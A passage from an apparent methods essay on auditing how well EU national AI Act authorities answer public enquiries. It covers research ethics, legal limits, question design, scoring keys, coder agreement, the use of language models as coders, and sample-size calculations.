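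Naurin and Öhberg (2019), in *Ethics in Elite Experiments*, asked 1,864 Swedish politicians and 3,755 other citizens to rate research practices from 1 (very problematic) to 7 (completely unproblematic). Over six practices, the politicians averaged 3.49 and the citizens 3.70. The politicians were therefore slightly more troubled, which counts against the common belief that people in public life can tolerate more. Both groups then rated an invented study that tested whether people favour job applicants with Swedish names. The politicians rated it about 5, whether the subjects were politicians or citizens. The citizens found it slightly more problematic when the subjects were politicians (5.08) than when they were other citizens (5.30).

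Naurin and Öhberg asked about experiments in surveys the politicians had agreed to answer, not about fake emails. Their most useful finding for an auditor is that both groups objected less to experiments than to researchers who never analyse the answers or never report back.

The British public seems to have been more relaxed about deception in research than Americans. King's College London's *Public show support for academic research involving MPs* (2023) describes a survey in which more than 8,000 UK residents rated their support for five hypothetical studies of MPs at an average of 5.5 out of 7. Support changed little when a study used invented constituents or upset the MPs. In the United States, Desposato found in *Subjects and Scholars' Views on the Ethics of Political Science Field Experiments* that both the public and academics reacted badly to deception and to missing consent, and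 in some cases half of the respondents would rather not be in such an experiment themselves. The difference may have less to do with nationality than with the question, because it is easier to approve of deceiving an MP than of being deceived yourself.

None of these surveys asked regulators' staff, who have less power than politicians and are not elected. An auditor could ask a few of them. APSA suggests showing a study to a small sample of people like the participants and asking for their view. Officials at data protection authorities would be suitable, since they do similar work and asking them would not reveal the test to the regulators being audited.

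A university researcher could also ask the heads of the 27 authorities to agree that tests might arrive during the year. In GAO's similar test of Medicare, the agency approved the questions and the operators thought the calls were real. However, a head could warn the staff or refuse. If authorities withdrew at the same rate as MPs, about seven of the 27 would drop out, and probably not the seven that answer their mail best. Unlike a government auditor, she cannot overrule a refusal, so she has reason to tell the authorities only after the test.

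### The time bill

Every test enquiry uses time that an official could have spent helping someone with a real problem. Suppose an auditor sends eight enquiries to each of 27 authorities over a year, and each reply takes 45 minutes. The 216 enquiries would take 162 hours to answer, or six hours for each authority.

The result depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Someone who has to read guidance, ask an engineer or consult another regulator will take much longer than 45 minutes. The table compares three cases against a working year of 1,700 hours.

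| Time needed to reply | Hours per authority | Hours for all 27 | Share of one official's year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes for every question | 6 | 162 | 0.4% |
| 45 minutes for four questions, four hours for the other four | 19 | 513 | 1.1% |
| A full day of 7.5 hours for every question | 60 | 1,620 | 3.5% |

Six hours a year is a small burden even for an authority with one person on the help desk, if the enquiries are spread out. Eight in one week would take about a sixth of that person's time and might delay a real enquirer. Sixty hours is too much to take from a very small office without asking. The hard questions take the most time to answer, but they also reveal the most about what the staff know. Adding a line such as "a short answer or a link is enough" would reduce the work, though it would also make the test easier.

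Daily Express' *Jacob Rees Mogg 'appalled' after MPs' staff wasted 650 hours* reports an estimate by the MP Chris Green of the staff time taken up by the MPs study. It works out at half an hour for each of the 1,300 emails, which seems too high because 26% of the offices whose data stayed in the study never replied and 54% only asked for a postal address. Even if Green was right, each MP's office lost an hour. The audit of AI authorities would take far less staff time in total but six times as much per office.

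It would be fair for auditors to give something back to the authorities they test. In *Proposing a Compensation Requirement for Audit Studies*, Butler and Desposato (2022) propose that researchers donate time or money to the communities they affect, commit to the donation before they start, and provide proof of it when they publish. They expect this requirement to discourage needlessly large studies. An auditor could give each authority something worth more than six hours of work, such as a collection of the best answers from all 27, translated and checked by a lawyer. One good explanation of the rules on emotion recognition could save an authority from writing its own.

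Test complaints burden regulators more than test questions do. Data protection authorities told the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights that handling complaints already leaves them too little time for investigations, and an invented complaint adds to that workload.

### Later enquirers and named officials

An official who has answered a researcher posing as a parent may be suspicious of the next real parent. After the Princeton emails, a website owner might well assume that a genuine data request is part of another study. If authorities began to demand proof of identity from everybody, this would hurt people with a reason to be discreet, such as an employee asking about their employer's software.

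Officials who think any message might be a test also have a reason to answer all of them properly, and Landgrave's result suggests that they do. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger. Either way, sending fewer enquiries and using real people as senders reduce the risk. It also helps to tell each authority after the study which messages were tests. New York's department received two complaints about hiring tools in two years. Eight undisclosed test complaints would have raised the total to ten, and anyone reading its records later could have concluded that the public had begun to notice the law.

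Harm to individual officials is easier to prevent, because an audit of authorities doesn't need their names. According to APSA, the acceptable damage to a person's reputation depends on their duties and influence on policy, so a school superintendent can expect less protection than a classroom teacher. By the same reasoning, a researcher may publish that an authority answered two of eight enquiries, since its head is responsible for that record, but should not publish a clerk's clumsy email. Omitting names may not protect staff in a very small office, since everyone in the ministry will know who runs the help desk. For small authorities, the researcher could report results in broad bands and leave out quotations from replies.

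### Legal limits

Lying to a public body can be a crime. In the United States it is a federal offence to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. An invented name on a general question may not be material, because it should not affect the answer, though researchers auditing for discrimination suspect that it does. Laws differ between countries, so an auditor needs legal advice in each one. Auditors cannot use invented senders in channels that require senders to identify themselves, such as the AI Office's complaints tool.

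Officials' names and email addresses are personal data under the GDPR, which makes no general exception for people at work or for information that is already public. Campbell and Bolet stressed that they had collected only public details such as MPs' names and constituencies. That reduces the possible harm, but the law still covers the data. The GDPR generally requires a researcher to inform people when she collects data from them, which a covert study cannot do at the time. Exemptions for academic work differ between countries. The researcher's safest course is to record the authority, the date and the score, delete signatures as soon as the replies are marked, and agree all this beforehand with her university's data protection officer.

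Researchers should never send regulators invented complaints about real companies. In Germany, for example, it is a crime to knowingly make a false accusation against another person to an authority in order to start official proceedings. Even where such a complaint is legal, it harms a company that is not part of the study. The company may have to hire lawyers or hand over documents, and its customers may hear of the complaint. APSA asks researchers to consider harm to other parties as well as to participants. If the authority takes the complaint seriously, inspectors will also spend days investigating a breach that never took place.

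If an auditor invents the company as well as the complaint, no real firm is accused, but someone at the authority still has to look for the company. There are better ways to test how an authority handles complaints. An auditor can test routing without accusing anyone by asking where and how to complain about a hiring tool. She can also find real breaches and report them truthfully, as Buntaine and colleagues did with Chinese factories.

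### Audits without invented senders

Some researchers have tested public offices without pretending to be anyone else. In *Can Social Pressure Foster Responsiveness?*, Moy (2020) sent public records requests to the mayors of 1,409 cities in all 50 US states, asking for archives of the mayors' emails. The requests gave the researcher's name, university and purpose. State laws entitle people to ask for such records, and most call for an answer within a reasonable time or a set number of days.

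Moy randomly varied one passage of the request. A control group of 469 mayors got the plain request, 469 got a version that appealed to their duty to the public, and 471 got one that mentioned a report and was meant to make them feel accountable to other mayors. After 25 days, 52% of the control group had responded, compared with 54% of the duty group and 45% of the accountability group, so the appeal to accountability backfired. By contrast, ben-Aaron, Denny and colleagues found in *Transparency by Conformity* that American county governments were more likely to comply with a records request if they knew that other counties already had. Hearing that colleagues have complied seems to affect officials differently from hearing that colleagues will be told about them.

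Moy describes the study as free of deception. The mayors knew who was writing, the request was real, and Moy planned to use the emails for further research. A strict reader of APSA's guidance could still object that the mayors presumably did not know the wording varied.

A records request would be a good but limited test of an AI authority. An auditor could ask how many complaints the authority has received, how many inspections it has opened, and what procedure it follows for complaints. Where the law sets a deadline for replies, silence would be easier to interpret than it would be after an ordinary question. The auditor would also get documents that can be checked against other evidence. But in many authorities the reply would come from a records officer, who may know nothing about AI. Officials may also withhold records for political reasons. *Measuring Government Openness Through Freedom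 of Information Requests* (2025) gives the example of Chicago, where, a month before the 2015 mayoral election, somebody asked for material on a fatal police shooting. The police released it that November, after a long court case.

Honest requests can also take a lot of work to answer. To answer Moy's, some cities would have had to go through the mayor's correspondence with lawyers or about staff disputes. Moy narrowed those requests, paid some of the costs, dropped most requests that would have cost more than a few hundred dollars, and sent the mayors' offices a report on handling such requests efficiently. An official may prefer answering a two-line question from a fictitious person to spending a week on a truthful request.

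Another approach is to recruit real people to send the enquiries. *Advantages, challenges and limitations of audit experiments with constituents* describes a British study in which constituents wrote to their MPs with their own opinions. Campbell and Bolet had considered using real constituents but rejected the idea because they would have needed about 1,300, many of whom would have had to pose as someone else. An audit of AI authorities would need at most 216 people, eight in each country. Real enquirers have different questions, which makes authorities hard to compare, but thousands of firms could honestly ask some of the same questions. For example, any employer thinking of buying software that watches staff on webcams can truthfully ask whether the law allows it.

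The standard from the King's review rules out invented senders if an honest design can answer the question. An honest design probably can when an auditor wants to know how well authorities answer, because one real employer per country can send each authority the same question. To find out whether authorities treat a lawyer better than a parent, or a foreigner worse than a citizen, the auditor would need senders who differ in only that respect, and real people rarely do. The case for invented names is strong only for such comparisons, and the auditor would still have to justify taking up officials' time.

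### What firms would learn from a ranking

Companies could use a published ranking to find weak regulators. If they then moved their business to the lowest-ranked countries, the audit would harm the people it was meant to help.

Firms do seem to adjust to enforcement. Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it* describes a study in which researchers visited the same popular websites from ten places around the world. On 525 shared sites, visitors from Germany and Spain met about half as many connections to trackers as visitors from elsewhere. The researchers note that regulators in those two countries bring cases. Both countries also apply the GDPR, so enforcement may not be the whole explanation. But the companies running these sites evidently knew where to track less without a ranking of authorities. Large companies have lawyers who follow enforcement, so an audit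 would mostly inform everybody else.

The AI Act also limits what a company could gain by moving, because each national authority polices the systems on its own market. A firm that sells hiring software in Germany answers to the German authority wherever it has its headquarters. A firm that needs an outside assessment can choose an approved organisation in another member state, but the reply rates of market surveillance authorities would not show which of these organisations is lenient. The more realistic danger is that a firm takes less care in countries where it expects no inspection.

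A ranking by replies is also a poor guide for a company that wants to escape inspection. An authority that leaves its public mail unread may still have excellent investigators, and a firm that took its silence for weakness could be caught. The auditor should therefore describe her results as a record of which authorities answer the public, and keep phrases like "weakest regulator" out of the headline, because journalists will repeat them.

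The researcher should also show each authority its own results some weeks before publication. Officials can then correct mistakes in the marking and fix what they can, such as a dead email address or a missing entry in a switchboard's directory. Some of the gaps in the published report would then already be closed, making it less useful to a firm looking for them. An authority might use the time only to polish its replies, but a few weeks of that would do no harm.

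Withholding the results altogether would protect the public only if firms had no other way to learn which regulators fail to reply. Complainants would lose more than firms, because someone who has written to an office that doesn't reply needs to know that they should try the ombudsman or a court instead of waiting.

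## What should the enquiries ask, and how should replies be scored?

The real firms and citizens who write to the authorities on an auditor's behalf need to ask both easy and hard questions, so that she can see where an office fails.

### Four steps of difficulty

The enquiries can use four types of question, in increasing order of difficulty. A contact question tests whether the public can reach the office. A routing question tests whether staff know which matters their office handles and who handles the rest. A rule question requires them to apply settled law, and a judgement question requires them to weigh technical evidence.

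The contact question requires no knowledge of AI:

> I run a small business and have some questions about the EU AI Act. Can I send them to this address? If not, where should I send them?

Any reply that gives a working channel is correct, even if the office says it doesn't advise individual firms and points to the Commission's AI Act Service Desk. The relevant provision, Article 70(2), obliges member states to publish electronic contact details for their authorities.

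For routing, a citizen could write:

> I use an AI chatbot app. The company that makes the app also developed the AI model behind it. If I wanted to complain that the app doesn't tell people they are talking to an AI, should I write to you or to someone else?

The correct answer is the Commission's AI Office. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) rewrote Article 75(1) so that the AI Office alone supervises the maker of a system that runs on the maker's own model. The exceptions include AI in regulated products and critical infrastructure, but not an ordinary chatbot app. A reply that offers to pass the complaint on is also correct, because Article 75 lets a market surveillance authority with good reason to suspect a breach ask the AI Office to assess the case. The AI Office must then say within four months whether it will use its powers.

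An office could get full marks here by referring every question to the AI Office. The auditor can detect this by adding a matching question in which the app's maker licenses the model from another company. That question must also state that the app isn't part of a very large online platform or search engine, because the AI Office alone supervises those apps too. The correct answer is then a national authority or, for Denmark in early August 2026, that no authority is responsible yet.

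The rule question comes from a shop:

> We are a furniture shop with 12 staff. We are buying a chatbot from a software company to answer customers on our website. It will be called Emma and have a photo of a woman. The software company says it is enough to mention in our terms and conditions that we use AI. Is that right?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) and (5) of the EU AI Act has required that customers be told clearly, by the start of the chat at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI. The Act makes an exception where this is obvious, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) limit the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". A photo of a human makes the AI less obvious. Under the guidelines, a notice that appears only in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is a vague label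 such as "assistant".

The judgement question is about evidence:

> We are choosing software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. If a supplier showed us a test in which the software picked 10 of 20 men and 9 of 20 women, would that prove that the software meets the AI Act's rules on bias? We have read that the ratio must be at least 0.8.

The Act sets no minimum ratio between selection rates, so the software hasn't passed just because the women's rate is 0.9 of the men's. The 0.8 threshold is an American rule of thumb about discrimination in hiring. With 20 people in each group, the test is also far too small. The 95% confidence interval runs from a gap of about 36 percentage points in favour of men to one of about 26 points in favour of women. Article 10(2) requires the suppliers of high-risk systems to look for harmful bias and correct it, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview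 lists CV-sorting software as an example of one. Those requirements will apply to such software from 2 December 2027, though ordinary discrimination law already covers the firm's hiring.

A good official would tell the firm that no ratio proves compliance and suggest asking the supplier for a much larger test. An official who knows the Act by heart but has never worked with data might notice only the missing ratio.

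None of the four messages mentions a deadline or accuses anyone, and a real person could truthfully send each of them.

### The answer key

The auditor should answer the questions herself before she sends them, and have others answer them too. She can give the draft questions to three lawyers from different member states, who answer without seeing each other's work or hers.

Suppose each of the three lawyers gets 90% of yes-or-no questions right, and their mistakes are independent. All three will be right on about 73% of the questions (0.9³) and all three wrong on 0.1% (0.1³). If the researcher keeps only the questions on which they agree, wrong answers in her key should be very rare. She will lose about a quarter of her questions, so she needs to draft about 11 to end up with eight.

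The lawyers' mistakes won't be independent, because all three will consult the same guidelines. Those guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. The answer key should therefore rest on the wording of an article wherever possible and cite the guidelines only as support. Asking the Service Desk to check the key is risky, because the desk may be answering for some of the authorities, and its replies would then be scored against a key it had checked.

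Disagreement between the lawyers is useful too. The answer to the shop's question is clear on the terms and conditions but less clear on who must fix the problem. Article 50(1) puts the duty on the provider, normally the software company, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it to use under their own name. But a shop that retrains the chatbot on its own data and runs it under its own name also becomes a provider, and lawyers could disagree about whether calling it Emma is enough. The auditor can drop that point, or give credit to any reply that raises it and explains what it depends on.

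Answers to judgement questions always need to be marked on their reasoning. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2026), which has a co-author at the AI Office, reports that nobody has agreed what level of bias, robustness or accuracy counts as compliance in a given setting. It also reports that engineers asked about robustness turn to a benchmark, while lawyers think of obligations, and neither group can easily check the other's work. Writing the marking key for the judgement question therefore takes an engineer or statistician as well as lawyers. The key could award one point for explaining that the Act sets no ratio, one for noticing that the test is too small, and one for suggesting a sensible next step.

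The key also needs a date, because correct answers can change. Until the summer of 2026, a firm asking when the high-risk rules would apply to its hiring software should have been told "2 August 2026". The amendment moved that date to 2 December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. Parliament approved the change on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, but it did not take effect until 27 July. An official who replied "2 August 2026" on 10 July was quoting the law in force, and the firm might have rushed to comply unnecessarily. The best answer that week would have given the old date and mentioned the postponement.

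A less visible change was to Article 4. The original Act required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it, while the amended article only requires them to take measures to support such knowledge. A reply that quotes the old duty is now too strict. The guidelines on chatbots were also delayed. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, they would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. So for a while, an official could rely on Article 50 but not, strictly, on the guidelines that explain it.

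Coders should score each reply against the law on the day the office sent it. This can still be difficult when a rule changes while the auditor is waiting for a reply. Companies whose image generators were already on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to mark their output as AI-generated, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. If one of them had asked about this on 25 November, the correct reply on 1 December would have been different from the correct reply on 3 December. It is simpler to leave out questions whose answers will change within the reply period, unless the auditor is repeating a question before and after a change to find out whether the office keeps up.

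### Equivalent questions in different languages

The audit should use each country's own language. Questions in English would partly test the staff's English and would favour Ireland and Malta.

One translator can put the question into, say, Slovene, and a second who hasn't seen the original can translate it back. Comparing the two English versions will reveal most changes of meaning, but it is less likely to reveal a change in difficulty. The Act's official term for "provider" may be an everyday word in one language and legal jargon in another, and an official who sees jargon may assume that a lawyer is writing. A shop owner in each country should read the final version and say whether she would have written it that way.

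Machine translation can introduce errors that are easy to miss. The English version of *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, tells companies to inform people that they are communicating with a "UI system". UI stands for *umetna inteligenca*, Slovene for artificial intelligence, but in English-language software design it means "user interface". The page switches between AI and UI throughout. If a Slovene official's reply went through the same software, a coder who read only the English could mark a correct answer as nonsense.

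National advice can differ from the Commission's without being wrong. The same AKOS page recommends repeating the notice several times while somebody uses the chatbot. Under the Commission's guidelines, one prominent notice is probably enough in most cases, and reminders are for riskier ones, such as AI companions or chatbots for vulnerable people. A Slovene official who advises the furniture shop to repeat the notice should get full marks for correctness, unless the official presents this as a legal duty.

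The rule and judgement questions draw on EU law that is the same in all 27 countries, so one answer key can serve for all of them. The contact and routing questions need a separate key for each country, because the right address depends on whom its government has appointed. Offices may also have unequal access to the guidance. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) were available in 23 languages, with no Romanian version listed, when the Commission last updated their page on 5 November.

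### The scoring sheet

Researchers who audit officials have been inconsistent about judging the quality of replies. Fewer than half of the experiments that Costa pooled measured it at all, and they used labels such as "friendly" or "helpful", which can mean quite different things, since a friendly reply may be useless. Time limits also varied widely, from 14 days in one experiment to ten months in another. An auditor of AI authorities should therefore publish her scoring sheet along with her questions, so that others can repeat the exercise.

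| Item | What the coder records |
|---|---|
| Reply | Whether a substantive reply arrived before the deadline |
| Days taken | Working days from sending to the first substantive reply, leaving out that country's public holidays |
| Routing | The office dealt with the question, passed it on, named the right body, named a wrong one, or named none |
| Correctness | Right, wrong or no answer, on the one point that the enquirer would act on |
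| Completeness | How many of the other points in the key the reply covers |
| Honest uncertainty | Whether the reply is firm where the law is settled and open about doubt where it isn't |

Scoring correctness and completeness separately avoids the kind of dispute that GAO had with Medicare's managers over incomplete answers. Honest uncertainty also needs its own score, because caution suits some questions and not others. "There is no agreed threshold" is the best way to start an answer about bias tests. But "We cannot give legal advice, please consult a lawyer" is a poor reply to the furniture shop, because Article 50 is clear on its question.

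The auditor shouldn't add the six items into a total score, because that would mean deciding how much speed should count relative to accuracy, and nobody has a good way to do that. She can publish the items separately and use the share of all enquiries sent that received a correct reply in time as the main figure.

Here are two invented replies to the furniture shop, both sent in November 2026. One arrives after two working days:

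> Thank you for your question and for your commitment to trustworthy AI. Under the AI Act's risk-based approach, a customer service chatbot counts as limited risk. Following the simplification package of July 2026, the obligations for your system will apply from 2 December 2027. Until then, a reference in your terms and conditions is sufficient and reflects good practice. We wish you every success with your project!

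The other takes nine working days:

> No, the terms and conditions are not enough. Customers must be able to see at the start of the chat that Emma is an AI. This has applied since 2 August.

The key's other points are that the notice must come by the start of the chat, that the rule already applies, and that somebody has to work out whether the software company or the shop is responsible.

| Item | Fluent reply | Brief reply |
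|---|---|---|
| Reply | Yes | Yes |
| Days taken | 2 | 9 |
| Routing | Dealt with the question | Dealt with the question |
| Correctness | Wrong | Right |
| Completeness | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Honest uncertainty | No, certain but mistaken | Yes, firm on a settled rule |

The fluent reply would score best on response rate, speed and friendliness. But the official has applied the new date for high-risk systems to chatbots, which is an easy mistake to make. The reply sounds up to date, so the shop has no reason to doubt it and will probably break the law.

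The brief reply loses a point for not saying who is responsible. The shop needs that answer because it still has to persuade a software company that disagrees. The official could have given it in one more sentence.

### Two coders and their agreement

Even a good scoring key leaves room for judgement, so two people should score every reply without seeing each other's scores. They also shouldn't know which authority wrote it, since a scorer who admires the Dutch civil service may read a vague Dutch reply generously. Deleting names and logos won't always hide the country, because a reply in Estonian almost certainly comes from Estonia. One solution is for a native speaker with legal training to score the original while another person scores an anonymous English translation. If their scores differ, the translation may be wrong or one of them may have made a mistake.

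The auditor should then report how often the two agreed. The raw percentage can flatter the coders, because two people who both mark most replies as right will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders score 100 replies. Both mark the same 70 right and the same 10 wrong, but they disagree on the other 20, of which each marks 10 right. They agree on 80% of replies, but because each marked 80 replies right, chance alone would make them agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, which is poor. If they had agreed on 40 right and 40 wrong, and split the other 20 the same way, raw agreement would still be 80%, but kappa would be 0.6.

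The two assistants who checked voter ID replies for White and colleagues disagreed on 23% of them. If each judged about two-thirds of the replies accurate, their kappa was a little under 0.5. Many methodologists want at least 0.8 before they trust the scores and treat anything under about 0.67 as too weak to use. Coders should agree more often when they use a key that lists specific points than when they are simply told to judge accuracy. The auditor can check this by having both coders score 30 practice replies, and can then rewrite any part of the key that they read differently.

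After the coders have finished, a third person can settle their disagreements. The auditor should calculate kappa first, because the settled scores no longer show where the coders disagreed. A high kappa doesn't prove that the scores are right, since two careful coders will give the same wrong score if the key has the wrong date.

### Language models as coders

A language model can cheaply score thousands of replies in every EU language. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) tested ChatGPT on sorting tweets and news articles by topic, relevance and similar features. ChatGPT's accuracy was on average about 25 percentage points higher than that of paid online workers, and its labels matched across repeated runs more often than trained human coders' labels matched each other. However, deciding whether a legal explanation is correct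 is harder than sorting tweets, and a model can be consistent because it repeats the same mistake.

A fluent reply can also mislead a model that scores it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested this by taking 23 answers that contained lists and adding reworded copies of the list items, which gave no new information. Two of the three models tested each preferred the padded version 21 times out of 23, while the strongest, GPT-4, did so only twice. Current models are far more capable, so those error rates are out of date. An auditor can run the same check on the model she plans to use by giving it padded and trimmed versions of replies that she has already scored.

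If a language model scores the replies, errors that are more common for some countries than others distort a ranking more than errors that are frequent but even. Suppose the authorities in Germany and Estonia both answer 80% of enquiries correctly, but the model wrongly rejects 5% of the correct German replies and 20% of the correct Estonian ones, perhaps because it has read much less Estonian. If it makes no other mistakes, Germany scores 76% and Estonia 64%, a 12-point gap caused entirely by the model's errors. Egami and colleagues showed in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) that conclusions can be seriously biased even when a model labels 80% to 90% of texts correctly. They have experts score a random sample of the texts as well, and use the differences to correct the overall result. To rank countries, the auditor would need such a sample in each language.

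In a small audit, this sample would include nearly every reply. If two people each spent ten minutes on every reply, scoring all of them (at most 216) would take no more than 72 hours of work in total. A model would be more useful as a third coder, to flag replies where its score differs from both of theirs. The auditor should delete officials' names before giving it the text, and a person should decide the final score. A model could save much more work if the audit grew to cover several regulators in every country each year. By then the auditor would have hundreds of human-scored replies and could check the model's scores against them in each language.

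## How many enquiries are needed, and how should they be assigned?

The EU will have only 27 single points of contact, so an auditor with a larger budget can send more enquiries but cannot add authorities to the sample. Eight enquiries to each, 216 in all, are enough to sort authorities into broad groups and to detect large differences in how they treat different senders, but not to rank the 27 countries.

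### What eight enquiries show about one authority

Suppose an authority answers four of its eight enquiries correctly. Its score is 50%, but the exact 95% confidence interval for its long-run rate of correct answers is about 16% to 84%. The same score could therefore come from an authority that rarely answers correctly or one that usually does.

The results are uncertain even when the auditor has written to every contact point in the EU, because she has still sampled the weeks, the wording and the officials on duty. If her third email had arrived when a different person was reading the inbox, the score might have been five or three.

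Chance alone can produce large differences in authorities' scores. If each of 27 authorities received eight enquiries and had a 50% chance of answering each one correctly, we should expect about one authority to get seven or eight right and about one to get none or one right. Newspapers would then name a best and a worst regulator in Europe, even though all 27 were equally likely to answer correctly.

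Reliability, the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same ranking of offices, depends on how many enquiries each office receives. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the relation:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of enquiries per office and r is the share of the variance in single replies that lies between offices. If the auditor marks every reply 1 or 0, some of the variation in her marks comes from lasting differences between authorities, and the rest from everything else. An r of 20% is a fairly generous assumption. With an average score of 50%, it means that the authorities' long-run rates have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, so that nearly two-thirds of them lie between 28% and 72%.

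| Share of variance between offices (r) | 4 enquiries | 8 enquiries | 16 enquiries | 32 enquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 30% | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

A reliability of 0.67 means that if she ran the audit twice, she could expect the two sets of scores to correlate at 0.67. Sixteen enquiries would raise that to 0.80 but double the burden on each authority, to 12 hours even if every reply took only 45 minutes. She could instead send eight in each of two years and combine the results, but if an office changed between the two years, its score would average its old and new performance.

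Nobody has measured r for AI authorities. The auditor can estimate it from her own results, but only roughly with 27 offices. If her estimate were 20%, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 9% to 37%, which corresponds to a reliability of about 0.4 to 0.8 for her scores. She should publish that reliability range with the scores.

### Groups instead of ranks

The largest attempt to grade individual organisations by correspondence audit needed far more data than this and still sorted them into only a few grades. *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2023) used an experiment that had sent up to 1,000 fictitious job applications to each of 108 large American companies, about 84,000 in all. The paper graded 97 of the companies by how much less often they contacted applicants with distinctively Black names than those with distinctively white names.

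The economists treated putting two companies in the wrong order as four times as bad as putting them in the right order was good. Under that rule, one company should rank below another only if the probability that it discriminates more is at least 80%. Otherwise the two should share a grade. The method gave three grades, or four once they took each company's industry into account. With four grades, 11 companies got the best and five the worst, and about 5% of pairs were expected to be in the wrong order.

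An auditor who compares authorities' response rates has an easier task than the economists had, because she needs only one rate for each authority. They needed the gap between two rates at each company, which is noisier. But she cannot send anything like 1,000 enquiries to one AI authority, which may have only one inbox. The economists could send that many applications to a company because they spread them over as many as 125 vacancies, all in different counties, so that few recruiters would see many of them.

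The economists' report card also uses a technique that suits small audits, partial pooling, which pulls each office's score towards the average of all offices. In its simplest form:

estimate = average + reliability × (office's score − average)

With an average of 50% and a reliability of 0.67, an authority that answered seven of eight enquiries correctly (88%) has an estimated long-run rate of 75%, and one that answered one correctly (13%) has an estimated rate of 25%. An authority with a very high score is probably good but was probably also lucky, and the formula removes the expected luck. This makes predictions better on average but underrates authorities that are exceptional, so the auditor should print the raw count beside the estimate.

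Under the same assumptions, a difference of one reply is weak evidence that one authority is better than another. If the long-run rates are spread evenly on both sides of 50%, an authority with five correct replies has only about a two-thirds chance of having a higher long-run rate than one with four. With five correct replies against three, the probability just reaches the 80% that Kline and colleagues required.

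She could therefore report three bands: six to eight correct replies, three to five, and two or fewer. On these assumptions, seven or eight of the 27 authorities would fall in each of the outer bands and about 12 in the middle. Even the closest pair from the outer bands, an authority with six correct replies and one with two, would be in the right order with a probability of about 96%. The borders are arbitrary, since an office with six correct replies is hardly distinguishable from one with five. She should fix them before she sees any results, so that she is not tempted to choose borders that favour her own country.

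### What random assignment can detect

The 216 enquiries are more informative when they all bear on one question about authorities in general. Suppose half come from firms in the authority's own country and half from firms elsewhere in the EU. The smallest difference in response rates that the audit can reliably detect is

2.8 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 108) ≈ 0.19, or 19 percentage points.

The 108 is the number of enquiries in each group, and 0.5 × 0.5 is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome when the response rate is near 50%. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a test at the usual 5% level, and 0.84, for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference if the true difference is this large. If the response rate is near 20% or 80%, the detectable difference falls to about 15 points.

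The calculation treats the 216 enquiries as independent, although they go to only 27 offices. How much this matters depends on how the enquiries are assigned. The table assumes that 20% of the variance lies between offices and that the difference between the two kinds of sender is similar across offices.

| How the auditor assigns the two versions | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|
| Half the offices get eight domestic enquiries each, the others eight foreign ones | About 30 points |
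| She treats all 216 as unrelated | 19 points |
| Every office gets four domestic and four foreign enquiries | About 17 points |

If a researcher assigns each office only one type of enquiry, a few excellent offices may all end up in the domestic group and create a gap between the groups by themselves. Sending every office four enquiries of each type removes its general level of performance from the comparison between types. It also keeps the offices' overall levels comparable, because every office handles the same mix.

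Seventeen points is still a large difference. An audit of the 27 contact points would have about a 75% chance of detecting a gap of 16.5 points, which Köhler and colleagues found between local and foreign senders in American cities, and about a 40% chance of detecting a gap of the German size (10.8 points). To detect a gap of five points, which is typical of the American experiments on race, she would need about 2,500 enquiries even with the best assignment. That is 93 per authority, which would take each one about 70 hours to answer at 45 minutes a reply.

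If the audit finds no gap, the researcher cannot report that authorities treat foreigners equally, because the confidence interval would extend about 12 points on either side of zero.

Accusing a single authority of bias would be harder still. In *Audits as Evidence*, Kline and Walters (2019) calculated how many applications a regulator would have to send to one job opening before accusing the employer of discrimination. The usual four are too few, and even ten would identify only 7% to 10% of the employers that discriminate, while wrongly accusing fewer than 0.2% of the others. Investigating every employer whose result had a p-value below 0.01 would lead to many more accusations, most of them false.

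Chance can also make an even-handed authority look biased when a study compares 27 of them. Suppose each receives four enquiries from domestic firms and four from foreign firms, and answers four of the eight. An even-handed authority would answer all four domestic firms and no foreign ones only once in 70 times. Among 27 even-handed authorities, the chance that at least one would do so is about one in three.

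The auditor has several features to choose from:

| Feature | How real senders could vary it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen or firm | A shop owner writes with or without naming the shop | Some questions make sense only from a firm |
| Language | A bilingual sender writes in the national language or in English | English is an official language in Ireland and Malta |
| Domestic or foreign sender | A firm writes to its own authority, or to one in another country where it sells | A foreign firm's question may really be less urgent for the authority |
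| Difficulty | The sender asks about a settled rule or about a matter of judgement | All offices must get the same mix, or their levels are not comparable |
| Channel | The sender uses email, a web form or the telephone | Some forms demand identification, and calls leave no written reply |

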